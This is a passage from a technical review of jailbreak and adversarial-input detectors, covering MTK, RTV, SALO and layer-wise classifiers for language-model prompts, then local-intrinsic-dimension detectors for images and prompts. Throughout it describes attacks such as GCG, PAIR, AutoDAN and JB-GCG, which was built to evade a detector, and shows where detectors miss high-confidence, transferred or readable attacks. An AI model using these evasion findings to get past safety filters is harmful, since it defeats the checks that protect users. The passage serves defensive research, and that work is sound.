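In the table, SelfDefend and HSF fail badly, but SmoothLLM, HiddenDetect and SaP flagged OR-Bench prompts about as often as ordinary ones. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of Zhang and colleagues, who read the results as a general failure of detectors that use fixed features. MTK has the best combination of the two rates, and it leads the original SmoothLLM by two percentage points, or about ten prompts in 500.

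The OR-Bench test is also easier than it could have been, because Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered. They argue that a detector based on the model's internal state cannot let through a prompt that the model treats as harmful. That seems reasonable for a filter in front of a particular model, since the user loses little when it blocks a request the model would refuse anyway. But excluding refused prompts removes the most borderline cases, so the 2% would probably not hold for the whole of OR-Bench.

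### Overlap between the bank and the tests

The bank and the test prompts share source datasets, as the paper's appendix shows, although Zhang and colleagues state that the datasets are different, "eliminating data leakage risk". The bank includes prompts from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and all the generated test jailbreaks start from AdvBench requests. OR-Bench supplies both 200 of the bank's harmless prompts and the dangerous-sounding test prompts. In the experiment summarised in the last table, the ordinary harmless prompts came from Dolly, which supplies another 300 prompts to the bank. The detector's code page, *MTK*, also lists AdvBench, OR-Bench and Dolly as training data.

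This does not prove that identical prompts appear on both sides. Even an exact match on the malicious side, where a jailbreak's original request is in the bank and becomes its nearest neighbour, would raise the average rank by at most 1. A larger effect would require many AdvBench prompts that resemble one another. The size of the overlap is unclear because, according to the main text, the 800 malicious prompts were drawn evenly from three datasets, while the appendix lists 100 from AdvBench, 100 from MaliciousInstruct and 600 from SafeRLHF.

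The AdvBench overlap does not seem to inflate detection scores, because replacing AdvBench with SafeRLHF as the source of the bank's malicious half left the average AUROC on Llama 2 7B almost unchanged. Across three sources for the harmless half, detection AUROCs were 0.883, 0.879 and 0.894 with AdvBench, and 0.905, 0.929 and 0.818 with SafeRLHF.

The OR-Bench overlap is more of a problem. In MOOD, adding a few harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set removed most of the false positives on Swahili, and 200 OR-Bench prompts could do the same for OR-Bench. The 2% figure is best understood as the rate for prompts of a kind the defender had already sampled. Testing MTK on dangerous-sounding prompts from another collection, such as XSTest, would show whether it handles such prompts in general.

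The default settings may also inflate the results slightly. The default of 800 prompts per class gave the highest average AUROC over three attacks used for testing, at 0.938, compared with 0.838 for 200 prompts, 0.912 for 1,200 and 0.906 for 1,600. Replacing the isolation forest with a one-class support vector machine, another outlier detector, lowered the average to 0.878, and a detector based on principal components lowered it to 0.814.

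### Fifteen angles to the refusal direction

Derya and Sunar's Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) follows the refusal direction instead of an input's neighbours. At each layer, this direction is the average activation of harmful prompts minus the average activation of harmless ones. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it controls refusal in 13 chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. They also found that GCG suffixes work by suppressing this direction.

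For each prompt, RTV computes the cosine similarity between the activation *h* and the refusal direction *r*:

cos(*r*, *h*) = (*r* · *h*) / (|*r*| |*h*|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. RTV measures this at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to a cluster of harmless prompts and to a cluster of plainly harmful ones, and uses the smaller distance as the score.

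RTV therefore flags only prompts that resemble neither cluster. It lets through an undisguised request for bomb-making instructions, on the assumption that the model will refuse it.

The design grew out of JB-GCG, a version of GCG that Derya and Sunar built to evade an earlier detector called JBShield. In their plots, harmless prompts have mostly positive cosines at layer 18 and harmful prompts negative ones, while JB-GCG prompts sit near zero. By layer 32 the JB-GCG prompts have moved towards the harmful group. (The signs are the reverse of what the definition above implies, but flipping every sign leaves Mahalanobis distances unchanged.)

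At a 5% false positive rate RTV caught all 164 JB-GCG prompts, and at 1% it caught 133 of them. This is a good result on the attack that inspired the detector, so it says little about other attacks. For those, Derya and Sunar ran nine standard attacks with 50 prompts each, without recalibrating:

| Attack | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 58% | 77% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 97% |
| GCG | 88% | 98% |
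| Jailbreaks collected online | 96% | 91% |
| SAA (templates plus random search) | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 100% | 97% |
| Base64 | 100% | 97% |
| Puzzler | 100% | 99% |
| Zulu | 100% | 99% |

JBShield averages about 95% and RTV about 90%. The comparison favours JBShield because it calibrates on 30 examples of each attack and assumes the defender knows which attack to expect, while RTV needs no jailbreak examples. The figures are also imprecise, with only 50 prompts per attack, so the 58% for PAIR is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 72%. Still, RTV is clearly weakest on the attacks that produce readable text.

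All these results come from one model. The harmless prompts all came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, so RTV has not been tested on anything like OR-Bench. It could plausibly do badly on such a test, because a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous may well have cosines between those of harmless and harmful prompts, which is the range RTV treats as a sign of an attack.

### Reading the request before the attack

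RTV uses five tokens because the last one alone is not enough. With only the last token at the same three layers, it caught 152 of the 164 JB-GCG prompts. Derya and Sunar suggest that earlier tokens keep information about the original request because the suffix affects them less. This explanation is doubtful because a GCG suffix is usually about 20 tokens long and sits at the end of the prompt, so all five tokens are either in the suffix or after it.

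The argument is much stronger for earlier tokens. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so text an attacker adds after a harmful request cannot change the request's activations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used causal tracing to look for refusal signals in those earlier positions. They ran a model on "How to make a bomb?" and saved its activations, then ran it on "How to make a cake?" and copied in the saved activations at one token and three consecutive layers. If the model refused to explain how to make a cake, the copied activations were enough to cause refusal.

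Across 40 pairs of prompts, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. It then faded and partly recovered at the last token. At tokens farther from the harmful word, the effect appeared in deeper layers. A detector limited to the last token therefore misses the effect where it is strongest.

Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO that learns from the activations of many tokens across a window of layers. It caught over 85% of GCG prompts and over 97% of AutoDAN prompts across several models, with no examples of either in its intended training data. They set the threshold to flag 10% of XSTest, which consists mostly of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This is a harder test than flagging 10% of ordinary prompts, but it would still mean too many refusals for users who often ask such questions. The guarantee about earlier tokens also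 applies only to attacks that come after the request, so it doesn't cover PAIR, which rewrites the request itself, or Base64, which hides the harmful words.

### Separate traces at each layer

Several kinds of difference can appear at a layer, and not all of them concern harm. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for jailbreaks in eight models by training a separate classifier at each layer. They first stacked the activations into a three-way table, or tensor, indexed by prompt *n*, token *t* and activation entry *j*. They then approximated it as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

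*X*(*n*, *t*, *j*) ≈ *a*₁(*n*)*b*₁(*t*)*c*₁(*j*) + … + *a*₂₀(*n*)*b*₂₀(*t*)*c*₂₀(*j*)

Each pattern combines a profile over tokens with a direction in activation space, and *a*(*n*) measures how strongly the pattern appears in prompt *n*. The classifier's input for each prompt is the strengths of all 20 patterns. Jailbreaks and harmless prompts became separable at early layers in all eight models.

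The early separation may reflect writing style rather than harm. Three of the eight models are base models with no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass, yet jailbreaks stand out in them just as they do in chat models. The test jailbreaks were mostly role-play scenarios and instructions to ignore the rules, with no GCG or PAIR prompts, and a classifier could recognise that style without any information about harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a clear case of this problem with ordinary probes. Its early-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two harmless collections from each other with an AUROC of 0.866. A mid-layer probe reached 0.933 on harmful against harmless prompts.

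Kadali and Papalexakis also used their classifiers to intervene on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training disabled, skipping every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless replies intact. However, they counted garbled output as a successful defence and did not test skipping the same number of layers at random. Skipping enough layers will break most replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifiers found the layers that matter for jailbreaks.

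### What the extra layers add

The best available test is Derya and Sunar's ablation, which repeats the JB-GCG experiment with fewer measurements:

| Layers | Tokens | JB-GCG prompts caught (of 164) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Last five | 160 | 0.992 |
| 25 | Last five | 113 | 0.946 |
| 32 | Last five | 156 | 0.987 |
| 18 and 32 | Last five | 163 | 0.996 |
| 18, 25 and 32 | Last five | 164 | 0.995 |
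| 18, 22, 25, 29 and 32 | Last five | 164 | 0.996 |
| 18, 25 and 32 | Last one | 152 | 0.976 |

Using all three layers instead of the best single layer catches four more prompts, while using five tokens instead of one catches twelve more. RTV is named for a trajectory through the layers, but for this attack layer 18 alone provides most of the benefit. This result may not carry over to other attacks, because many of the JB-GCG prompts came from optimising activations at layer 18, and Derya and Sunar did not repeat the ablation on PAIR or AutoDAN, where there is more room to improve.

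Zhang and colleagues compared the first 16 layers, the last 16 and all 32 on two Llama models. The later half beat the earlier half. Using all the layers worked best, but the later half did nearly as well with half as many layers. They didn't test any single layer, so their results don't show whether combining layers beats using one. MTK's advantage over other detectors doesn't show this either, because MTK differs from them in several ways at once. HiddenDetect also combines layers (16 to 29), yet its AUROC averaged about 0.76 across the four models, against 0.94 for MTK. MTK's ranking and the malicious half of its bank may account for much of that gap.

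Neither detector uses the order of the layers. MTK's isolation forest treats its 32 ranks as separate measurements, and RTV's Mahalanobis distance does the same with its 15 cosines. Shuffling the layers in the same way for every prompt would leave RTV's scores unchanged and MTK's unchanged apart from random variation. Both detectors check for unusual combinations of values across layers, although words such as "trajectory" and "kinetics" suggest that they track movement.

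A more convincing reason to use several layers is that nobody knows the best one in advance. A defender who had picked layer 25 would have missed 51 of the 164 JB-GCG prompts, and the ablation could identify layer 18 only because the attacks were already available. Adding layers takes little extra computation, since the model computes their activations anyway. MTK would be well suited to measuring the benefit properly, because the rank at each layer can already be used as a score by itself.

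## Local intrinsic dimension in image classifiers

MTK records which stored prompts are nearest to a new one but discards the spacing between them. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) measures that spacing. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) used LID to detect perturbed images, and much of the later work on dimension and adversarial inputs builds on that detector.

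### Dimension from the spacing of neighbours

LID relies on the same growth law as the manifold test of Robinson and colleagues: in *m* dimensions, the volume within radius *r* is proportional to *r*ᵐ. Two radii and the two volumes are therefore enough to recover the dimension:

*m* = ln(*V*₂/*V*₁) / ln(*r*₂/*r*₁)

For a point cloud, the number of neighbours within a radius can stand in for volume. If 10 stored activations lie within distance 1 of a new one and 80 lie within distance 2, the dimension is ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. The formal definition uses a single radius and lets it shrink. If *F*(*r*) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance *r*, then

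LID = limit of *r* *F*′(*r*) / *F*(*r*) as *r* → 0

which equals *m* whenever *F*(*r*) is proportional to *r*ᵐ.

To estimate LID from data, take the *k* nearest neighbours, at distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, and assume that the power law holds out to *r*ₖ. A neighbour inside that radius then lies within distance *r* with probability (*r*/*r*ₖ)ᵐ, so its distance has probability density *m* *r*ᵐ⁻¹ / *r*ₖᵐ. The log-likelihood of all *k* distances is

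*k* ln *m* + (*m* − 1) Σ ln *r*ᵢ − *k* *m* ln *r*ₖ

Its derivative with respect to *m* is *k*/*m* + Σ ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ). Setting that to zero gives the estimator:

LID = −(mean of ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ))⁻¹

Here are two cases with *k* = 4:

| Distances | ln(*r*ᵢ/4) | Mean | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.39, −0.69, −0.29, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | −0.16, −0.11, −0.05, 0 | −0.080 | 12.5 |

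The fourth neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases. The number of neighbours around the first point grows steadily with the radius, while all four neighbours of the second point are between 3.4 and 4 away. Points that fill a high-dimensional ball show the second pattern, because nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface. The region within half the radius contains 31% of the volume in 1.7 dimensions and less than 0.02% in 12.5.

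The LID estimate depends only on ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged. LID can therefore separate points that density measures cannot. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points with the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same estimated density, but LIDs of 1.5 and 4.4. However, the estimate is noisy. Its relative error is roughly 1/√*k*, or 22% with 20 neighbours, and four neighbours would be far too few in practice.

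The LID estimate can be high because a point lies far from the data manifold, even when the surrounding data fill few dimensions. Suppose four stored points lie on a straight line, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units from a new point on the same line. The estimate is 1.7, as before. If the new point moves 5 units away from the line at a right angle, the distances become 5.1, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.4, and the estimate rises to 8.1, although the data still form a line. (The theoretical LID isn't defined there, because no data lie within 5 units.) Distance from the manifold may be most of what the estimator measures in an attacked image.

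### Why high dimension should help an attacker

Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues linked LID to adversarial vulnerability two years before the detector appeared. The conference version of their work, *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2017), studied classifiers that copy the label of the nearest stored example. It showed that the noise needed to turn a more distant neighbour into the nearest one shrinks, on average, as LID rises. Their follow-up, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), extended the argument to whole rankings of neighbours.

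The reasoning follows from the growth law. Let a stored point be the *a*-th nearest neighbour of a query, at distance *d*, and suppose an attacker wants to promote it to rank *b*. The cheapest way is to push it straight towards the query until it is as close as the current holder of rank *b*, at distance *t*. The push, as a fraction of the original distance, is 1 − *t*/*d*. Since the number of neighbours grows as distance to the power LID, (*t*/*d*) to that power is about *b*/*a*, and so

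relative push ≈ 1 − (*b*/*a*)^(1/LID)

Making a point's 100th-nearest neighbour its nearest requires a perturbation equal to 90% of the distance between them when the local intrinsic dimension (LID) is 2, 37% when it is 10, and 9% when it is 50.

The result assumes that the distances from the query to the data are independent draws from one distribution, and that this distribution follows a power law close to zero. It also holds only in the limit of an infinitely large data set. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020), by a co-author of the follow-up, corrected one part of the result by showing that a push slightly larger than the formula's value doesn't guarantee success, because the required push is itself random. In the example of the 100th neighbour, Furon's distribution implies that the formula's push is enough only about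 37% of the time. The required push still depends on LID, and the corrected distribution fitted six large data sets closely. LID was often above 30 for the features that a neural network computed from the standard image collections CIFAR and ImageNet, so a push of about 14% would typically promote the 100th neighbour there.

This theory gives the detector only limited support. It concerns the neighbourhood before the attack and implies that images in high-dimensional regions are easier to attack, whereas the detector relies on an attacked image having a higher LID than a clean one. Ma and colleagues argue informally that LID rises because, once a perturbation has pushed an image off the manifold, the image's neighbours are likely to come from the surfaces of several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

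*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that a normally trained two-layer network is more vulnerable to perturbations that leave the data manifold when the input has many more dimensions than the manifold. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives bounds that relate LID to the effect of a perturbation, but assumes that LID varies continuously and that every nearby point has data at arbitrarily small distances from it. Data on a thin surface violate the second assumption, because a point just off the surface has empty space around it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) that researchers have rarely checked the assumptions of such high-dimensional theories against real networks.

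### The 2018 detector

Ma and colleagues estimated LID at every layer of a classifier and trained a logistic regression on the estimates. They used three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The CIFAR-10 network had 12 layers, but they counted every operation as a layer, including pooling and the final class probabilities, which gave 26 values per image.

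Searching all the training images for neighbours would be slow, so they worked with minibatches of 100 clean images. For each minibatch they made an attacked copy and a copy with random noise of the same magnitude, then estimated each image's LID from its 20 nearest clean images (30 for SVHN). They trained the regression to separate the attacked images from the other two sets so that the detector would not flag ordinary camera noise.

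The attacks differ mainly in how they search for a perturbation. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step along the gradient of the classifier's error, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps. BIM-a stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the input, while BIM-b always runs for 50 steps. JSMA changes a few influential pixels. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) uses optimisation to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and was the strongest of the five.

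The main baseline combined Feinman and colleagues' density estimate with their uncertainty measure, which is how much the classifier's output varied over 50 runs with randomly chosen neurons switched off in each. Each cell shows the AUROC of LID, followed by the AUROC of the combined baseline.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 0.969 / 0.824 | 0.824 / 0.704 | 0.976 / 0.869 |
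| BIM-a | 0.996 / 0.992 | 0.825 / 0.813 | 0.876 / 0.836 |
| BIM-b | 0.998 / 0.988 | 0.998 / 0.989 | 0.997 / 0.995 |
| JSMA | 0.922 / 0.901 | 0.959 / 0.889 | 0.951 / 0.932 |
| C&W | 0.992 / 0.954 | 0.989 / 0.938 | 0.976 / 0.907 |

LID was better in all 15 cases. Ma and colleagues describe the margins as large, which is true for FGM and C&W but not for BIM-b, where there was very little room for improvement. A detector trained only on FGM images from CIFAR-10 also did well on the other attacks, with an AUROC of 0.82 on BIM-a and 0.90 to 0.93 on the rest. On CIFAR-10, C&W images only started to stand out in the fully connected layers after the convolutions, and stood out clearly at the final class probabilities.

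The evaluation also gave the detector an advantage it wouldn't have in use. As published, the algorithm includes an attacked image's clean original in its reference minibatch. A clean test image has no such close neighbour, because the estimate excludes the image itself. One very close neighbour can change the estimate a lot. If 20 neighbours give an LID of 12.5, replacing one of them with an original at 1% of the largest distance lowers the estimate to about 3. Noisy images also have their originals in the minibatch, so the original's presence alone doesn't distinguish attacked images from noisy ones, but a noisy image should stay near its original in deep layers while an attacked one moves away. Ma and colleagues didn't measure how much this contributed to their results. They presented the work as a study of what adversarial regions look like, with a detector as a proof of concept, and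 said that they had not tuned the attacks to be as strong as possible.

### High-confidence and transferred attacks

The C&W attack has a confidence setting, κ. At κ = 0 the attack stops once the wrong class barely outscores the others, and at higher values it continues until the wrong class leads by κ. Ma and colleagues trained their detector on images made with κ = 0. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) soon showed that the detector usually classified higher-confidence images as harmless, which left open whether retraining on such images would fix the problem.

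Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They trained one detector for each of five confidence levels and another on a mixture of all five. The table shows the share of C&W images each detector caught.

| κ | CIFAR-10, same κ in training | CIFAR-10, mixed training | MNIST, same κ in training | MNIST, mixed training |
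|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 54% | 45% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% | 31% | 32% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% | 49% | 39% |

Even when the detector was trained on the same attack and confidence setting it was tested on, it missed more than half of the adversarial images at κ = 20 and above. AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.99 at κ = 0 to 0.83 at κ = 40. EAD, a related attack which also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, was harder to detect even at κ = 0. For one version of EAD, the detector found only 43% of the images on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.82.

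The mixed detector had five times as many attack examples but was at most a point or two better at any level. Lu and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Weak and strong attacks may change the LID profile in different ways, so that no single set of regression weights suits both. An image that barely crosses the boundary may sit in the sparse region between two classes, while a high-confidence image may lie well inside the wrong class, among neighbours that look normal. This explanation can't be complete, though, because BIM-b also pushes images far past the boundary, and it was the easiest attack for Ma and colleagues to detect.

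An attacker without access to the target model can build adversarial images on another model and hope that they transfer. In tests by Lu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of transferred C&W images at κ = 0. This is weak evidence against the detector because the target classifier still labelled 96% of those images correctly, so hardly any of the attacks had succeeded. Even at κ = 40, the classifier labelled 84% correctly. The MNIST results are much better evidence of a weakness. With EAD at κ = 40, about 98% of the transferred images fooled the classifier and the detector caught only 31%, so roughly two thirds of all the images both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

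### Keeping the neighbours separate

The estimator averages over neighbours, so very different sets of distances can give the same LID. For example, distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and distances of 0.375, 4, 4 and 4 both give an LID of 1.7. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, therefore dropped the average and gave the classifier each term −ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ) as a separate feature, a method they called multiLID. The two sets become (1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0) and (2.37, 0, 0, 0), which a classifier can easily tell apart. With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, an image gets 260 features instead of 13.

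The tests covered six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with two networks for each CIFAR dataset and one for ImageNet. The original LID method performed close to chance on the attacks that make the smallest changes. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.62 for C&W and 0.60 for DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. MultiLID with logistic regression had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all 30 combinations of attack and network. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn non-linear rules, the AUROC was 1.000 in all 30.

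Some of the gain came from a better choice of layers. On CIFAR-10, moving plain LID to the last activation output of each block raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.99 against C&W and from 0.74 to 0.93 against PGD, which is closely related to BIM. Separating the neighbours without changing the layers helped even more, giving AUROCs between 0.987 and 1.000 on the four attacks in that comparison.

Lorenz and colleagues caution that they "do not claim to have solved the actual problem". Each detector was trained and tested on the same attack with the same settings. Their appendix reports far worse results when the attack changes. The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet of random forests trained on one attack and tested on another, with chance at 50%.

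| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | PGD | 1.000 | 99.6% |
| DeepFool | C&W | 1.000 | 89.4% |
| DeepFool | PGD | 1.000 | 50.6% |
| BIM | C&W | 0.861 | 50.0% |
| FGSM (a version of FGM) | C&W | 0.520 | 50.5% |
| FGSM | AutoAttack (a set of strong attacks) | 0.389 | 40.9% |

A detector trained on one attack transfers to similar attacks. On other attacks it can fail even when its scores rank the images perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000), because the threshold learned on the training attack may be useless for the new one. To set a new threshold, a defender would need either to collect examples of the new attack or to calibrate on clean images alone, and these accuracy figures don't test the second option. Averaged over all the other attacks, accuracy ranged from 52% to 69% on ImageNet, depending on the training attack, and from 73% to 86% for the better of the two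 CIFAR-10 networks.

Logistic regression trained on the plain LID profiles of DeepFool images on ImageNet had an AUROC of 0.003 on PGD and 0.000 on AutoAttack. Relative to the clean images, the PGD and AutoAttack images lay on the opposite side from the DeepFool images. The jailbreak detector HSF showed the same kind of reversal on Llama 3 8B. If two kinds of attack shift the profile in opposite directions, "adversarial images have higher local dimension" can't be a complete description. This also fits the trouble that Lu and colleagues had with mixed training.

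Part of the pattern could come from comparing adversarial images with their own clean originals. Lorenz and colleagues followed the evaluation setting of Ma and colleagues, with minibatches of 100. If the reference batch again included the clean originals, an image with a tiny perturbation would have one neighbour much nearer than the rest, and multiLID would pass that difference in distance directly to the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues found that three neighbours are enough for high accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The perfect scores are somewhat suspect until someone repeats the experiment without the originals in the reference batch, which would be an easy way to settle the question.

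### LID since then

LID is now more common as a baseline or a diagnostic than as a defence. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still uses it as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, alongside the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. The attacks tested are FGSM, BIM, C&W and DeepFool, all at least nine years old. The new framework matches or exceeds the baselines in easier settings, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, but needs further work on harder ones.

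Other researchers have applied LID beyond adversarial images. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses multiLID, with ten neighbours at eight layers, to recognise synthetic images. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) tracks LID through the layers of two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. It compares adversarial perturbations with benign ones that are equally loud relative to the speech. This control is useful because it separates the effect of an attack from the effect of any disturbance of that size.

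*GradID* (2025) instead measures the intrinsic dimension of gradients, which describe how the model's error changes when its parameters change slightly. The motivation is that adversarial images tend to lie in narrow, sharp valleys of the error surface and clean images in wide, flat ones, a difference that the positions of activations may not reveal. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies LID to language-model prompts, where the neighbours can be other words instead of other images.

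## Intrinsic dimension and curvature of a single prompt

The image detectors of the last section compared an image's activation with those of other images. In a language model, the token cloud of a single prompt has its own intrinsic dimension at each layer. A model with 32 layers gives each prompt a profile of 32 values, one per layer, and a detector could look for unusual profiles. This is difficult because a prompt has far fewer tokens than an activation has numbers, and because attacks are often longer than ordinary questions.

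### Two ways to count dimensions

The neighbour-growth estimator that researchers use for images also works on token clouds, but a simpler relative of it needs only two neighbours per point. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, divide the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. Call this ratio μ. If the points are spread evenly out to the second neighbour, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches to the second. In *m* dimensions, the chance that it lies within 1/μ of the ball's radius is the ratio of the two volumes, so

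P(ratio > μ) = μ⁻ᵐ

Half of all ratios exceed the median, so setting the probability to 1/2 gives

*m* = ln 2 / ln(median ratio)

Suppose five tokens have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.07, 1.12 and 1.30. The median is 1.07 and the dimension is 0.693 / 0.068, or about 10. A median of 1.41 would give a dimension of 2. The density of the points cancels out, which is the method's main attraction.

The full version discards the largest 10% of the ratios and fits a line to the rest, instead of using only the median. On a 20-dimensional test set with some extreme outliers, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 6 with every point included and 22 after discarding the largest ratios.

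The participation ratio measures the spread of the whole cloud instead of the spacing of close neighbours. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's main axes, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten equal variances give a participation ratio of 10. One variance of 9 and nine variances of 1 give 18² / 90 = 3.6, because a single direction dominates. The participation ratio can differ from the two-neighbour estimate, even for simple shapes. Points scattered at random around a circle have a participation ratio of about 2, because the circle extends in two directions. Their two-neighbour estimate is about 1, because a small section of the circle is nearly a straight line.

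### Why prompt length matters

The shortage of samples that troubles covariance estimates also limits the participation ratio, which can't exceed *N* − 1 for *N* points, as Vera (2026) notes in *Intention Collapse*. The estimate is too low well before it reaches this ceiling. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule:

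1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of points) + 1/(numbers per point) + 1/(true value)

If the true participation ratio is 100 and each activation has 4,096 numbers, the estimate is about 33 for a 50-token prompt and about 82 for a 500-token prompt. These estimates assume independent samples, but the tokens of a sentence are not independent, so the exact figures won't carry over to real prompts. Still, a classifier that receives uncorrected participation ratios can learn to tell long prompts from short ones.

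The two-neighbour estimate depends on sample size when the data are noisy, although Chun and colleagues describe it as insensitive to sample size and very sensitive to noise. Facco and colleagues tested it on a flat two-dimensional sheet with faint noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was correct, at 2. With more points, neighbours were so close together that the noise dominated the distances between them, and the estimate rose. With very few points, it fell towards 1. Adding tokens therefore doesn't always make the estimate more accurate, because it also changes the scale at which the cloud is measured. The estimate is less reliable in high dimensions, where the second neighbour is farther away and the density is less likely to stay even over that distance. It also has a random error of roughly 1/√*N*, or 10% for 100 tokens.

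The problem occurs in real prompts. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used another estimator to compute one overall dimension for the word vectors of each prompt, and compared the averages for eight collections of prompts. The dimension did not separate attacks from harmless prompts, but its correlation with prompt length was 0.92. Any study that reports a dimension gap between attacks and harmless prompts therefore has to show that the two groups are equally long.

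### How dimension changes through the layers

Viswanathan and colleagues controlled for length by taking 2,244 texts from the Pile, a mixed text dataset, and keeping the first 1,024 tokens of each. They ran the texts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. Their main estimator was Gride, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Gride extends the two-neighbour method to neighbours farther out, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Viswanathan and colleagues used the distances to the second and fourth neighbours. Two other estimators gave similar results.

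The dimension rose to a peak in the early to middle layers and then fell, although in OPT the peak came as late as layer 20 of 32 for the one prompt they plotted. They then shuffled texts in blocks, which ranged from 256 tokens (a few blocks per text) down to single tokens. Smaller blocks gave a higher peak. Their explanation is that tokens with related meanings lie close together, in a cloud of lower dimension, and shuffling destroys the context that relates them.

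Shuffling destroys the grammar along with the meaning, so a further experiment kept the word order of Wikipedia texts and replaced some of the words with random ones. Replacing 10% of the words measurably raised the average dimension, and the increase levelled off once around 40 to 60% were replaced.

A model's surprisal at a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token in advance. Texts with higher average surprisal also had higher intrinsic dimension in all four models, from the early layers onwards, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 for OPT.

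The proposed explanation starts at the last layer. A linear map turns each token's final activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary, so the cloud of scores should have nearly the same dimension as the cloud of activations (their dimensions correlate at 0.98 on a log scale). Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In a toy case where all probability distributions over *D* words are equally likely, the average entropy, or expected surprisal, is about ln *D* − 0.42, so more dimensions mean more uncertainty. Real score clouds don't meet this assumption, and their dimension correlates with entropy at only 0.6 in Llama. The argument also explains little about the early layers, beyond the fact that their dimension correlates with that of the last layer.

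### A probe on the layer profile

For detection, Viswanathan and colleagues used three public collections of prompts, which they call MALICIOUS, JAILBREAK and ATTACK. They selected 3,000 attacks and 3,000 harmless prompts, all 500 to 1,000 tokens long, and computed the dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B. They then trained a logistic regression to separate the two classes using these profiles, with 80% of the prompts for training and 20% for testing.

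The most informative comparison is with a second probe, which uses entropy. The tuned lens, a set of small trained maps, converts each layer's activations into provisional next-token predictions. The entropy of these predictions, averaged over the prompt, again gives one number per layer. The table shows accuracy, with chance at 50%.

| Collection | Dimension probe | Entropy probe | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
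|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| JAILBREAK | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| ATTACK | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

The wide lead over the two guard models is less impressive than it looks, because both probes were trained on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts and the guards were not.

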